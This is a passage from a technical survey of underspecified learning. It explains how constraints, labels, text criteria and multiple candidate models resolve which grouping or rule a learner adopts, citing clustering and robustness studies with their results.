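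Increasing the recordings from 100 to 460 hours of similarly clean speech raised the variation in one fairness measure by 37%. Adding 500 hours of more diverse and difficult speech reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The researchers could not tell whether the reduction came from the diversity or the quantity of the added speech.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much next-word probabilities differ between language models trained with different seeds. Early in training the models became more alike, then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but the smallest never did. Convergence was less reliable for rare words and words that carry content than for common words such as "the". An average over all words can therefore look stable while predictions about unusual subjects still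 depend on the seed.

Models that agree with one another can also share a mistake. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best large vision-language model it tested scored 37.9% on questions where a spurious feature suggests the wrong answer. The test targets a known weakness, so the score does not estimate how often such models fail in ordinary use. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that the models available in mid-2025 still relied on spurious features despite their size.

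### Predicting a failure before it happens

Other signals might warn of these failures when ordinary tests miss them. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images with a coloured corner pixel that always matched the answer. Depending on the random seed, some networks eventually had a lasting loss of accuracy on images without the pixel, and others did not. A simple predictor used measurements such as the network's confidence over the previous 100 training steps to estimate whether a lasting loss would begin within the next 200.

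The predictor was right 74% of the time on runs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different type of network, although a version that used only the confidence and uncertainty of the network's answers transferred better. The experiment shows that a warning signal can exist. It does not establish that developers can rely on one, because the task is artificial and Monin left out runs in which the loss began very early.

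Other methods use unlabeled new data to estimate a model's accuracy after a shift. *ALSA* (2025) presents one whose average error stayed below 10% on every dataset tested, while each method it was compared with exceeded 10% on at least one. According to the paper, however, no such method can be correct under all conditions.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change in data that could have either of two causes. A music service wants to predict which customers will cancel, and its records suddenly show less listening. Customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a database fault may have replaced some customers' listening figures with zeros, in which case their behaviour has not changed.

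Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared two ways of estimating the prediction model's F1 score. The first assumes that the customers have changed, and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. Its estimate was off by 0.01 on average when the customers had changed, but by 0.16 when the database was at fault. The second method assumes that only the records have changed. Its error was 0.05 for the database fault and 0.41 for the real change in behaviour. Assuming that the score had stayed the same gave errors of 0.09 and 0.12, which were smaller than either method's error when used for the wrong cause. To choose between the methods, the service needs information beyond the listening figures, such as a log showing that the database had failed to match some customers with their listening history.

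## Telling a learner in advance which grouping is wanted

A user who wants to group photographs of animals by species has to supply the criterion, meaning the attribute to group by, because the photographs don't contain it. The user can name the criterion, but saying whether two of the animals belong in the same group can be enough.

### One pair of animals

In 2001 Kiri Wagstaff and colleagues built such remarks into k-means as two kinds of constraint. A must-link constraint requires two items to share a group, and a cannot-link constraint requires them to be in different groups. The algorithm is ordinary k-means, except that it assigns each item to the nearest centre it can join without breaking a constraint. If no such centre exists, the run ends without producing a clustering.

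Suppose the dataset has one animal from each corner of the square. If the user states that the white cat and the black cat belong together, that rules out four of the seven possible divisions, including the colour split. Of the three that remain, the species split has the lowest objective value, 1.00, compared with 1.33 for each of the two that isolate one of the dogs, so this one pair is enough to select the species split.

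Linking one white cat to one black cat also settles the choice for all 100 animals, though by a smaller margin. The colour split then has to put one of the two cats on the wrong side, which raises its value to 1.04, while the species split stays at 1.00. However, a run that starts from a white cat and a black cat can stop at this amended colour split, with the other 98 animals sorted by colour as before, so the user still needs to compare several runs.

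A pair helps choose between the two splits only if its animals match in one attribute and differ in the other. Linking two white cats fits both splits, and so does separating a white cat from a black dog. About half of all pairs on the square qualify, but only 9.5% do in the shelter where 190 of the 200 animals are white dogs or black cats. A program can look for useful pairs itself. The method in *Personalized Clustering via Targeted Representation Learning* (Geng, 2025) asks users about the pairs that are hardest to cluster or easiest to get wrong.

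Sometimes the constraints come from background knowledge, so nobody has to answer questions. Wagstaff and colleagues used GPS readings from cars to find the lanes of a road. Two readings had to be in the same group if they came from a car that had not changed lanes, and in different groups if they were more than four metres apart, measured across the road. K-means found the lanes far more accurately with these constraints than without them.

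#### Learning a distance from the pairs

Constrained k-means applies the remark directly only to the animals it mentions. In 2002 Eric Xing and colleagues instead used pairs to change the distance itself, which affects every animal. Let S be the pairs that the user calls similar and D the pairs that the user calls dissimilar. The method looks for a matrix A that solves

$$\min_{A \succeq 0}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in S}(x-y)^{\top}A\,(x-y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}A\,(x-y)}\ \ge\ 1$$

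The first sum pulls similar pairs together. The condition keeps dissimilar pairs apart, since otherwise the method could shrink every distance to zero. (A ⪰ 0 means that no squared distance can be negative.)

For the animals, A can hold one weight for species, $a_s$, and one for colour, $a_c$. The white cat and the black cat differ by 0 in species and 2 in colour, so their squared distance is $4a_c$. This is smallest when $a_c = 0$, which removes colour from the distance. If the user names no dissimilar pairs, D can consist of all the other pairs, and the condition then forces $a_s$ above zero. The k-means error is now 0 for the species split and $a_s$ for the colour split, so a remark about two animals leads k-means to group all hundred by species. The learned distance also works for animals photographed later.

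#### Correct pairs that make the result worse

A method that generalises from one pair can choose the wrong grouping if that pair is unrepresentative, even when the link is correct. Suppose a black cat photographed from behind gets a species reading of +1, as if it were a dog. The user correctly links it to an ordinary black cat, but the two differ only along the species axis. The method therefore shrinks that axis to zero, and k-means sorts the animals by colour. If the user supplies both this pair and the earlier one, the two pairs affect the two axes about equally, which roughly restores the tie.

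Ian Davidson, Wagstaff and Sugato Basu found in 2006 that this is a practical problem. They drew many sets of constraints from the correct labels of standard datasets and compared clustering with and without them. Constraints helped on average, but some sets lowered accuracy even though every constraint in them was correct. They proposed two measures for recognising good sets. Informativeness is how much the constraints add to what the algorithm would have found anyway, and coherence is how far the constraints agree about which items should be close. The two black-cat pairs are incoherent in this sense. Earlier studies had mostly missed the problem because they reported averages over many sets, whereas a user normally has only one.

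### Labels for some of the categories

If somebody labels 100 animals as cats or dogs, the labels determine, for each of the 4,950 pairs, whether the two animals belong in the same group. Labels for only some of the categories can also show how to sort the rest, as in the earlier example of the supermarket's pasta. In the task called generalised category discovery, the learner receives labelled images from some categories and has to sort an unlabelled set that contains both those categories and new ones.

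Vaze and colleagues tested this approach on Clevr-4, whose images can be correctly grouped in four independent ways. For each grouping, they gave the learner labels for 2,100 to 2,300 images from five of the ten categories and left more than 6,000 images for it to sort. In the grouping by count, the labelled images show one to five objects, and the learner has to find the categories for six to ten. The learner is told that there are ten categories.

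The approach that takes the least compute is to run k-means on a pre-trained network's embeddings while keeping the labelled images in their groups. Vaze and colleagues found that this improved the results for some groupings but could not overcome the network's bias towards shape or colour. Overcoming that bias requires changing the network itself.

#### How µGCD works

Their method, µGCD, first trains a network on altered copies of images, as in the contrastive training described earlier, but also treats labelled images of the same category as partners. The network therefore learns to bring two red scenes together even if one shows cubes and the other teapots.

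The second stage adds a classifier with one output per category, new ones included, and makes two copies of the whole network, a student and a teacher. Each sees a different altered copy of the same image. The teacher's output, a probability for every category, becomes the student's target. Where a true label exists, the student learns from that too. The loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda_1)\,L_{\text{teacher}}+\lambda_1\,L_{\text{labels}}-\lambda_2\,H(\bar p)$$

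where $\bar p$ is the student's average output over a batch and H is its entropy. Subtracting the entropy rewards the student for using all the categories. Without that term, the classifier tends to put everything into the categories that have labels.

After each step, the teacher's weights move a little towards the student's rather than being updated from the loss. The update is $\theta_T \leftarrow \omega\theta_T+(1-\omega)\theta_S$, with ω rising from 0.7 to 0.999 during training. Because the teacher changes slowly, one bad prediction about a new category does less damage to later targets.

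#### Results on Clevr-4

The table compares µGCD with two earlier methods, GCD and SimGCD. GCD consists of the first stage followed by clustering. SimGCD trains the representation and the classifier together and has no slow-moving teacher. All the networks started from random weights to avoid biases from pre-training. The figures for the three discovery methods are averages over five seeds.

| Method | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count | Average |
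|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | 62.4% | 93.9% | 90.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% |
| SimGCD | 58.1% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 67.6% | 80.1% |
| µGCD | 69.8% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 75.5% | 84.9% |
| µGCD, new categories only | 55.5% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 65.2% | 78.0% |
| Labels for all categories | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 99.0% |

K-means on the embeddings of most pre-trained networks scored about 12% on colour, but labels for five colours are enough for the learner to work out the other five. Going from labelled textures or counts to new ones is much harder. µGCD correctly sorted 99.0% of the images with labelled textures but only 55.5% of those with new ones. On shape, µGCD did worse than SimGCD because of occasional bad runs, including one that put no images in the "star" category and too many in "gear". Starting the classifier from k-means centres mostly fixed this.

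Other influences still affect the grouping when labels are provided. When SimGCD started from DINOv2, which strongly favours shape, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 87.4% on colour and from 67.6% to 51.3% on count, although it improved on texture. The alterations matter even more. Training the GCD method with random colour changes cut its accuracy on colour from 84.5% to 26.1%, because the changes trained the network to ignore colour even though the labels were based on it.

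Partial labels can also leave the wanted grouping ambiguous. If the labelled animals are cats and dogs and the unlabelled ones include lions and wolves, the user might want four species or two families. Giving the learner the number of groups resolves this, but users do not always know that number. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, µGCD's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 62.0% when it used an estimate of 231 kinds instead of the true number.

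### A criterion in words

Since about 2023, researchers have let users specify a grouping by writing a word such as "colour", so they don't have to label two thousand images to convey it. These methods rely on models that have learned how language and images are related.

#### Questioning a model about each image

*Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced IC|TC, a method that groups images using text descriptions of them. A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, first describes each image according to the user's criterion. A language model then turns each description into a short label and merges all the labels into as many group names as the user requested. Finally, it uses each description to assign the image to one of those names. Unlike k-means, IC|TC gives the user named groups.

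A set of 9,532 photographs of people doing things was grouped by action, location and mood, with accuracies of 77.4%, 82.2% and 79.3%. The location and mood figures were measured on 1,000 images that a person had labelled. SCAN, a clustering method that takes no criterion, scored 39.7%, 35.9% and 25.0%. Accuracy on actions fell to 15.2% when the criterion was left out of the second and third steps, so it has to be present throughout. The choice of multimodal model also matters a great deal. With BLIP-2 in place of LLaVA, accuracy on mood was only 28.6%.

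The method makes several requests to large models for every image, which is expensive for big collections. It also loses whatever the descriptions leave out. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) gives the example of bird species that IC|TC can't separate because their captions are too similar.

#### Projecting embeddings onto a list of words

A cheaper approach asks a language model about the criterion once, instead of asking about every image. In the method of Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Representation Learning for Customized Tasks*, known as CRL, a language model lists words for the criterion, such as "red", "green" and "blue". CLIP embeds each word in a short phrase, and because CLIP places images and text in the same space, the method can compare them. It replaces an image's embedding i with its dot products with the words:

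$$r = (\,i\cdot t_{\text{red}},\ i\cdot t_{\text{green}},\ i\cdot t_{\text{blue}}\,)$$

K-means then runs on r, which records how red, green and blue each image is. On Clevr-4, this raised accuracy on colour from 12.2% to 88.1% without any training, but accuracy on texture rose only from 13.1% to 25.1%.

The weakness is that the words' embeddings do not point along a single attribute. Suppose that, in the coordinates of the square, the embedding of "white" is (0.6, 0.8), mostly colour but leaning towards dogs. A white dog then scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, a white cat 0.2, a black dog −0.2 and a black cat −1.4. The white cat is closer to the black dog than to the white dog. K-means on these scores would separate the white dogs from everything else instead of splitting by colour, because that gives a slightly lower mean squared error (0.35 against 0.36).

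Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, measured this leakage. They projected CLIP's embeddings onto the directions spanned by colour words and trained a linear classifier to recover shape from the result, which it did with 97.9% accuracy. Their remedy, SP-CRL, first removes from each image's embedding the directions that belong to an unwanted criterion, then projects it onto only the main directions of the colour words. Accuracy in recovering shape fell to 66.4%, while colour stayed at 97.5%. Clustering accuracy on colour rose from 70.8% with plain projection to 89.9%. However, removing shape before clustering by texture made the texture result worse, presumably because the two share directions in CLIP.

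Another option is to change the image encoder. In *FocalLens* (2025), encoders that take the user's text as input perform much more evenly than CLIP across retrieval by shape and retrieval by colour.

#### CoTeMIC

CoTeMIC, Wang and colleagues' method, learns from sentences what to ignore. It uses CLIP unchanged and trains three small components in turn.

Suppose the user wants to group fruit by colour. A language model (GPT-6 in the experiments) lists 20 colours and 20 kinds of fruit. The method inserts every combination of colour and fruit into ten pairs of templates, which gives 4,000 pairs of descriptions. In each pair, the full description mentions both attributes ("A photo shows a cherry. The fruit is red."), while the target description mentions only the colour ("The fruit is red.").

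The first component, the text router, is a two-layer network that transforms CLIP's embeddings of these sentences. Wang and colleagues train it with the contrastive loss given earlier, treating the two descriptions in each pair as partners, except that the loss pushes a sentence away only from sentences with a different colour. The descriptions of the red cherry and the red apple both have "the fruit is red" as a target, so the router has to move them to the same place, which it can do only by discarding the kind of fruit. Random tinting trains an image network to ignore colour in much the same way, but with the text router the user decides what varies between partners.

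A router trained on sentences does not fit images perfectly, because CLIP's image embeddings lie in a somewhat different region from its text embeddings. The second component, the image adapter, adjusts the image embeddings. It trains on unlabelled images, learning to make the router's outputs similar for two altered copies of the same image. Used alone, this objective lowered mean accuracy over eight criteria from 62.5% to 45.0%, as the embeddings drifted away from the region where the router works well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the overall spread of the adapted embeddings close to that of the originals, and accuracy rose to 66.3%.

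The third component, the clustering head, assigns each image to a group. Its objective rewards confident assignments, groups of similar size, and agreement between neighbouring images, meaning those that resemble the same colour words. This step added about one point. The reward for similar sizes prevents the head from putting most images into a few groups, but it could hurt the clustering in a collection where 80% of the animals are cats.

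The table shows the accuracy of k-means at two stages and of the complete method. The fruit are apples, bananas, cherries and grapes.

| Criterion | K-means on CLIP | K-means after the text router | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clevr-4, shape | 78.0% | 85.4% | 96.5% |
| Clevr-4, colour | 12.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Clevr-4, count | 19.1% | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| Clevr-4, texture | 13.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
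| Fruit, species | 66.6% | 68.1% | 78.1% |
| Fruit, colour | 49.1% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Playing cards, number | 18.5% | 51.2% | 51.9% |
| Playing cards, suit | 44.6% | 65.0% | 73.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the router, and so from sentences alone. CoTeMIC's mean NMI over 16 criteria in seven collections was 68.90, where 100 is a perfect match, compared with 59.45 for the next best method, CRL. For flowers, CoTeMIC scored 91.2 on species and 95.2 on colour. For the fruit in the table, it scored 69.3 and 66.4, with a standard deviation of about 6 points between seeds.

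The comparison with CRL is fair because both methods used the same version of CLIP. IC|TC and two other methods that query a multimodal model did worse on average, but Wang and colleagues ran them on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, and a current model might well change the ranking. Even so, IC|TC scored higher than CoTeMIC at grouping playing cards by number, 61.0 to 44.3. Other methods also did better than CoTeMIC at grouping faces by the direction they are turned, and photographs by whether their subject belongs on land, in the air or in water.

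Its lowest scores were for count (30.2) and texture (22.1), but no competing method did better on either. The second-best method on texture, with 18.0, was an older one that uses no language.

### What the guidance takes for granted

Words, like rescaling, can only bring out what an embedding already contains. With 1,000 labelled images, a linear classifier identifies colour from CLIP's embeddings with about 99% accuracy. Texture is represented much less clearly. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on ten labelled images per category, accuracy was 70% for colour and 36% for texture. CoTeMIC's results fit this pattern. They also depend on the network, as accuracy on the number of a playing card rose from 51.9% with CLIP to 89.1% with SigLIP.

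Labels can help more here, because µGCD trains the network itself. It scored 69.8% on texture and 75.5% on count, about twice CoTeMIC's scores. The tests differed in several ways, and µGCD had seen labels for half the categories, but its accuracy on the new categories alone was also well above CoTeMIC's overall figures. On colour, CoTeMIC reached 94.5% without any labelled images, so two thousand labels would add only a few points.

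CoTeMIC also needs descriptions of the attributes to ignore. When Wang and colleagues trained the router on target descriptions only, accuracy on fruit colour fell from 77.1% to 60.3%. If a user wants to group by species and lists only colour as a distraction, the router isn't trained to ignore the background. SP-CRL can use a multimodal model to generate the unwanted criteria, which helps if the model's output includes the right ones.

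Some criteria are hard to put into words. The instructor who wanted students to separate photographs of two particular cats could not have asked a language model for a list of words that tell them apart. A few labelled photographs would convey the criterion, and a few pairs marked as the same cat or different cats might too.

Even a named criterion needs interpreting, and a language model now does part of that. Kwon and colleagues point out that "mood" can mean the mood of the person or of the scene, and that a group called "animals" can be divided by habitat, diet or species. When asked to sort photographs of seven musical instruments into two groups, their method, IC|TC, returned brass and strings. To get two sensible groups, the researchers had also added instructions to merge similar instruments and keep the groups about equal in size. The result matched the answer key for 97.7% of the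 images, but the key lists the flute and the saxophone as brass. Both are woodwinds, so this grouping would not suit someone sorting instruments for an orchestra.

The choice of language model seems to matter little for simple criteria. SP-CRL's accuracy on colour stayed between 87.7% and 90.9% with word lists from four different models, which shows that the models agree about what colours there are. It is weaker evidence that they would agree about a criterion like "mood", and models that agree with each other could still all differ from the user.

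An attribute that the written criterion doesn't mention can also affect the grouping. When Kwon and colleagues grouped 160 photographs by occupation, IC|TC tended to put male craftsmen among the labourers. After they added an instruction to disregard gender, the imbalance between men and women in the craftsman group fell from 27.2% to 4.4%. They noticed the problem because they had gender labels and were looking for it.

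Kwon and colleagues expect users to read the groups and rewrite the criterion until the result is right. This suits a user who recognises the wanted grouping on sight. But an analyst exploring a new collection of photographs has no criterion to write down and no basis for saying which photographs belong together.

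## Producing several groupings and choosing among them

An analyst who cannot name a criterion may still recognise a useful grouping when they see one. A program can therefore return several good groupings of the same photographs and let the analyst choose. This also helps users who don't know there is a choice, because they cannot tell from a grouping by colour that a grouping by species would have fitted the data equally well.

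### Searching for a second grouping

Alternative clustering starts from a grouping the user already has and searches for another good one that shares little information with it. The limit on shared information matters because a good grouping has many near-copies, such as the 200 on the square that each misplace a single animal, and the analyst would learn nothing new from them.

A typical objective takes a measure of quality and subtracts a penalty for dependence on the known grouping $C_1$. With quantities defined earlier, we can write it as

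$$S(C) = \frac{B(C)}{V} - \lambda\,\mathrm{NMI}(C, C_1)$$

B/V is the share of the squared distance that a grouping accounts for, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose k-means has returned the species split of the square and λ is 1. The last column shows a further search that subtracts a penalty for each of the two splits.

| Grouping | Quality, B/V | Score with species known | Score with species and colour known |
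|---|---|---|---|
| Cats / dogs | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| White / black | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| One corner / the other three | 0.33 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| White cats and black dogs / black cats and white dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second search finds the colour split. The third finds the crossed split, or another grouping just as uninformative, because no good groupings are left and the penalty favours any grouping that differs from the earlier ones. The analyst should therefore check the quality of each result as well as its score, and stop when the quality drops sharply.

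The size of the penalty, λ, also matters. In the earlier example where shape accounts for 30% of the squared distance and colour for 20%, once shape is known, shape scores 0.30 − λ and colour scores 0.20, so colour wins only if λ is above 0.10. When the attributes are correlated, too large a penalty can favour a worse grouping. In the shelter where r is 0.9, the NMI between species and colour is 0.71. With λ = 1, the colour split scores 0.191, but a spoiled version with five white dogs and five black cats in the wrong groups scores 0.194, only because it resembles the species split less. With λ = 0.5, the correct colour split scores 0.55 and the spoiled version 0.46.

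*Iterative Spectral Method for Alternative Clustering* (2019) uses an objective of the same form, but measures both terms with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear dependence. It searches for a grouping and a projection of the data at the same time. In the square example, with species already known, the best projection would keep the colour axis and drop the species axis, so the analyst could also see that the new grouping is based on colour.

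The survey in *Alternative Blockmodelling* (2019) covers another family of methods, which works with pairs of data points. One of these, COALA, places a cannot-link constraint on every pair that the first grouping put together, as *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (2023) describes. If there is one animal at each corner and the first grouping is by species, COALA may not join the two cats or the two dogs. The nearest permitted pairs have the same colour, so it splits the animals by colour. The user sets a threshold for how much quality COALA gives up before it breaks a constraint.

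A simpler method requires each new grouping to use a direction at right angles to the last. *Deep Incomplete Multi-View Multiple Clusterings* (2020) notes that these directions can still produce the same clusters. The child who sorted giraffes and zebras by neck length could switch to coat markings, a separate measurement, and get the same two groups. The paper therefore penalises dependence, again measured with HSIC.

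### Why averaging can lose both groupings

Consensus clustering does the opposite, combining many groupings into one. A common version runs a clustering method repeatedly, records how often each pair of items is grouped together, and clusters the items using those frequencies as similarities. This works well when the runs are noisy copies of one grouping, because the errors from a few misplaced items in each run cancel out.

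Suppose instead that half the runs on the square return the species split and half return the colour split. Two white cats are together in every run. A white cat is with a black cat in half the runs, with a white dog in the other half, and never with a black dog. These frequencies have the same symmetry as the square, so averaging the runs restores the original tie between the two splits. In 2005, Ana Fred and Anil Jain proposed applying single linkage to such frequencies as the final step. Here, as on the original square, single linkage would usually separate one corner from the other three, a grouping that no run returned.

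If 60 of 100 runs return the species split, the consensus will match it, and the analyst won't see what the other 40 found. Comparing the runs before averaging them is safer. Here, any two runs are either identical or 0.5 apart, so the runs fall into two clear groups. The analyst can average within each group and look at both results.

### Several predictors from one set of labels

Labels can leave the same ambiguity, for instance if every labelled white animal is a dog and every labelled black animal is a cat. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method for this case called DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. As well as the labelled examples, it needs unlabelled ones from the setting where people will use the network. The loss is

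$$L=\sum_i L_{\text{labels}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(f_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term makes each head $f_i$ fit the labels. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled examples, so minimising it makes the heads more independent. The third compares each head's overall mix of predictions with an expected mix, and is zero when they match. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by predicting "dog" every time.

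Suppose the labelled photographs show only white dogs and black cats, and the unlabelled ones show all four kinds equally often. A head that fits the labels can classify the white cats and black dogs in four consistent ways: by species, by colour, all as cats, or all as dogs. Two heads that both classify by species share 1 bit of information. If one head labels all the white cats and black dogs as cats and the other labels them all as dogs, the heads share only 0.12 bits, but each splits its answers 75 to 25 instead of 50 to 50, which the third term of the loss penalises. A species head and a colour head share no information and each split their answers 50 to 50, so that pair has the lowest loss.

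Lee and colleagues trained the heads to give independent answers rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a head could reverse all of another head's answers and still use the same feature.

The user must then choose a head. One way is to label the few examples on which the heads' predictions differ most and keep the head that gets the most right. Another is to inspect heat maps of the image regions each head relies on, which requires no new labels.

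#### Results

The main test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Lee and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for standard training and 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately. Using labels to pick the better of those two networks raised the score to only 36.0%, so different random seeds had not produced a network that reliably classified by bird instead of background. On tumour slides from a hospital absent from the training data, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides.

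Other results were weaker. Many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain already fitted as treatment, and a standard classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC (the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one) only from 0.717 to 0.737. On celebrity photographs in which the misleading correlation was incomplete, DivDis scored 55.0%. A rival method, JTT, scored 81.1% when tuned with labels for the misleading attribute, but 40.6% when tuned without them.

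#### Later criticism

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example. They assumed the user always picks the best candidate, so any failure came from the search for candidates.

A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix of unlabelled examples didn't suit it. DivDis worked best when the two features were unrelated in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT worked best when they always conflicted. In our animal example, D-BAT would suit an unlabelled collection of only white cats and black dogs.

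The choice of network mattered too, since switching from the best pre-trained network to the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets compared. The best network can also depend on the unlabelled images. In an experiment with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With different unlabelled images and the same labelled ones, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

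Benoit and colleagues also saw no meaningful improvement when they increased the number of candidates from two to five. They prove that a set of candidates can be diverse and still contain nothing useful. Suppose two unlabelled animals are both dogs, and three candidates label them "cat, cat", "cat, dog" and "dog, cat". Every pair of candidates disagrees on at least one animal, but no candidate labels both correctly. Diversity therefore helps only if the network's inductive bias already favours patterns that people care about.

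### Several hypotheses while a model adapts

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled images it receives, often by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were nearly equal, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so entropy did not identify the most accurate run.

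Their remedy is to adapt K copies of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and to keep everything else fixed. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell(X;\theta_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)$$

where ℓ is the entropy loss of copy $\theta_i$ on the images X, and Ω is a penalty that pushes the copies apart. One version of Ω penalises copies whose losses respond to changes in the image in the same way. The researchers used three copies and averaged their predictions.

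A single adapted copy of a vision transformer had a mean accuracy of 60.6% across 15 kinds of image corruption, with images arriving one at a time. Averaging over three copies without the penalty raised this to 62.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to between 62.9% and 63.4%, depending on the penalty's form. Averaging alone therefore produced more than half of the gain. Making predictions with three copies took about three times as much computation as with one.

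Averaging suits this task because every copy is meant to identify the same kind of object. It would not suit a species head and a colour head. Given a white cat, the species head would output "cat" and the colour head "dog", so the average would favour neither label, as in consensus clustering.

### How many labels the choice takes

If the candidates follow different criteria, the user has to choose one, and the number of labels needed depends on how often the candidates disagree. When species and colour have correlation r, the two rules disagree on a share d = (1 − r)/2 of the animals, as we saw earlier. The probability that n random labels all fall on animals where the rules agree is $(1-d)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one useful label, this must be no more than 0.05:

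$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}$$

| Correlation r | Share of animals on which the rules disagree | Random labels needed | Labels needed if chosen where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 59 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 598 | 1 |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough | No such animal exists |

At r = 0.9, about 56 of the 59 labels fit both rules, so they don't help choose between them. In the shelter with only 200 animals, 51 random labels are enough because nobody labels the same animal twice. A program that has both rules can find a white cat or a black dog and ask for its label. Lee and colleagues tested this on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck. One chosen label was enough to select the better head, while random labelling took about 32.

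A single label is enough only if it is correct and one of the two rules is exactly right. If the person labelling makes a mistake 5% of the time, one label selects the wrong rule 5% of the time, while the majority of three labels does so about 0.7% of the time. Heads that both make errors are harder to tell apart. For N heads, Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m=\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

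random labels are enough to select the best with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is its lead in accuracy over the runner-up. For two heads with a lead of 5 points and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,500 labels. It is a cautious figure that covers every case, so fewer will often do.

At r = 1, no label from the training data helps. Suppose later animals include all four kinds in equal numbers. The species rule and the colour rule then disagree on half of them, so any prediction method's error rates under the two possible truths must add up to at least 50%, and the method must be wrong at least 25% of the time under one of them. The earlier result of Khanzadeh and colleagues on causal models is a bound of this form. The user needs a new kind of example, such as a photograph of a white cat, or one of a black cat edited to change the cat's colour.

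### Asking which pattern the user meant

A learner can ask only if it has noticed the ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old fable about a network meant to detect tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. A person might notice both patterns and ask which one was meant, or draw a picture that would settle it, such as a tank under clouds.

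Ordinary methods for choosing questions may not produce that picture, because many of them assume that the learner has the right concept and only needs to find its exact boundary. The tank detector would show the user meaningless images of medium brightness, and the user would correctly answer "not a tank" each time. From these answers the detector would learn that tanks need very bright light, which would reinforce its mistake.

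Arbital suggests blocking the concept already learned and checking whether the learner can find a different one that also fits. Alternative clustering does this with its penalty, and DivDis does it by training heads to be independent. The system can then ask the user about a case where the concepts differ. It could also ask in words. "Do you want these sorted by species or by colour?" is easier to answer than a series of questions about photographs, if a person or model can describe the candidates correctly.

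### Human judgement as a prior

A program can't ask a person about every rule that fits, because there are too many, including artificial ones like "cog". One option is to rank the rules by how plausible a person finds them, as in Paul Christiano's proposed scheme, imitative generalisation. Suppose all the labelled photographs of huskies were taken on snow, and the new photographs show some on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with white pixels in its lower half" fit the labels equally well, but a person who has never seen a husky would find the first far more plausible.

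The scheme searches for the description z that maximises

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find description z, and $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that they would give image x the label y if they followed z. If two descriptions predict the labels equally well, the second term cancels, so a description that people consider 19 times as plausible as the other gets a probability of 95%. People then use the chosen description to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

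This is a research proposal, not yet a working method. A written description of everything a network can learn about dog breeds might be too long for anyone to judge, and people's sense of what is plausible can be wrong, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Judging plausibility also does not settle the choice between grouping by species and grouping by colour, since people find both plausible. Human judgement can shorten the list of candidates, but the user may still have to choose from it.

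### When the wanted grouping is missing

All these methods can fail because the candidates do not include the grouping the user wants. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, any of which could explain the labels. With four heads, the best head for each picture scored 99.4% on a handwritten digit, 75.1% on a house number, 66.1% on a garment and 53.4% on a photograph of an object. Guessing would score 50%, so no head had properly learned to use the photograph, and further labelling could not have selected one that did.

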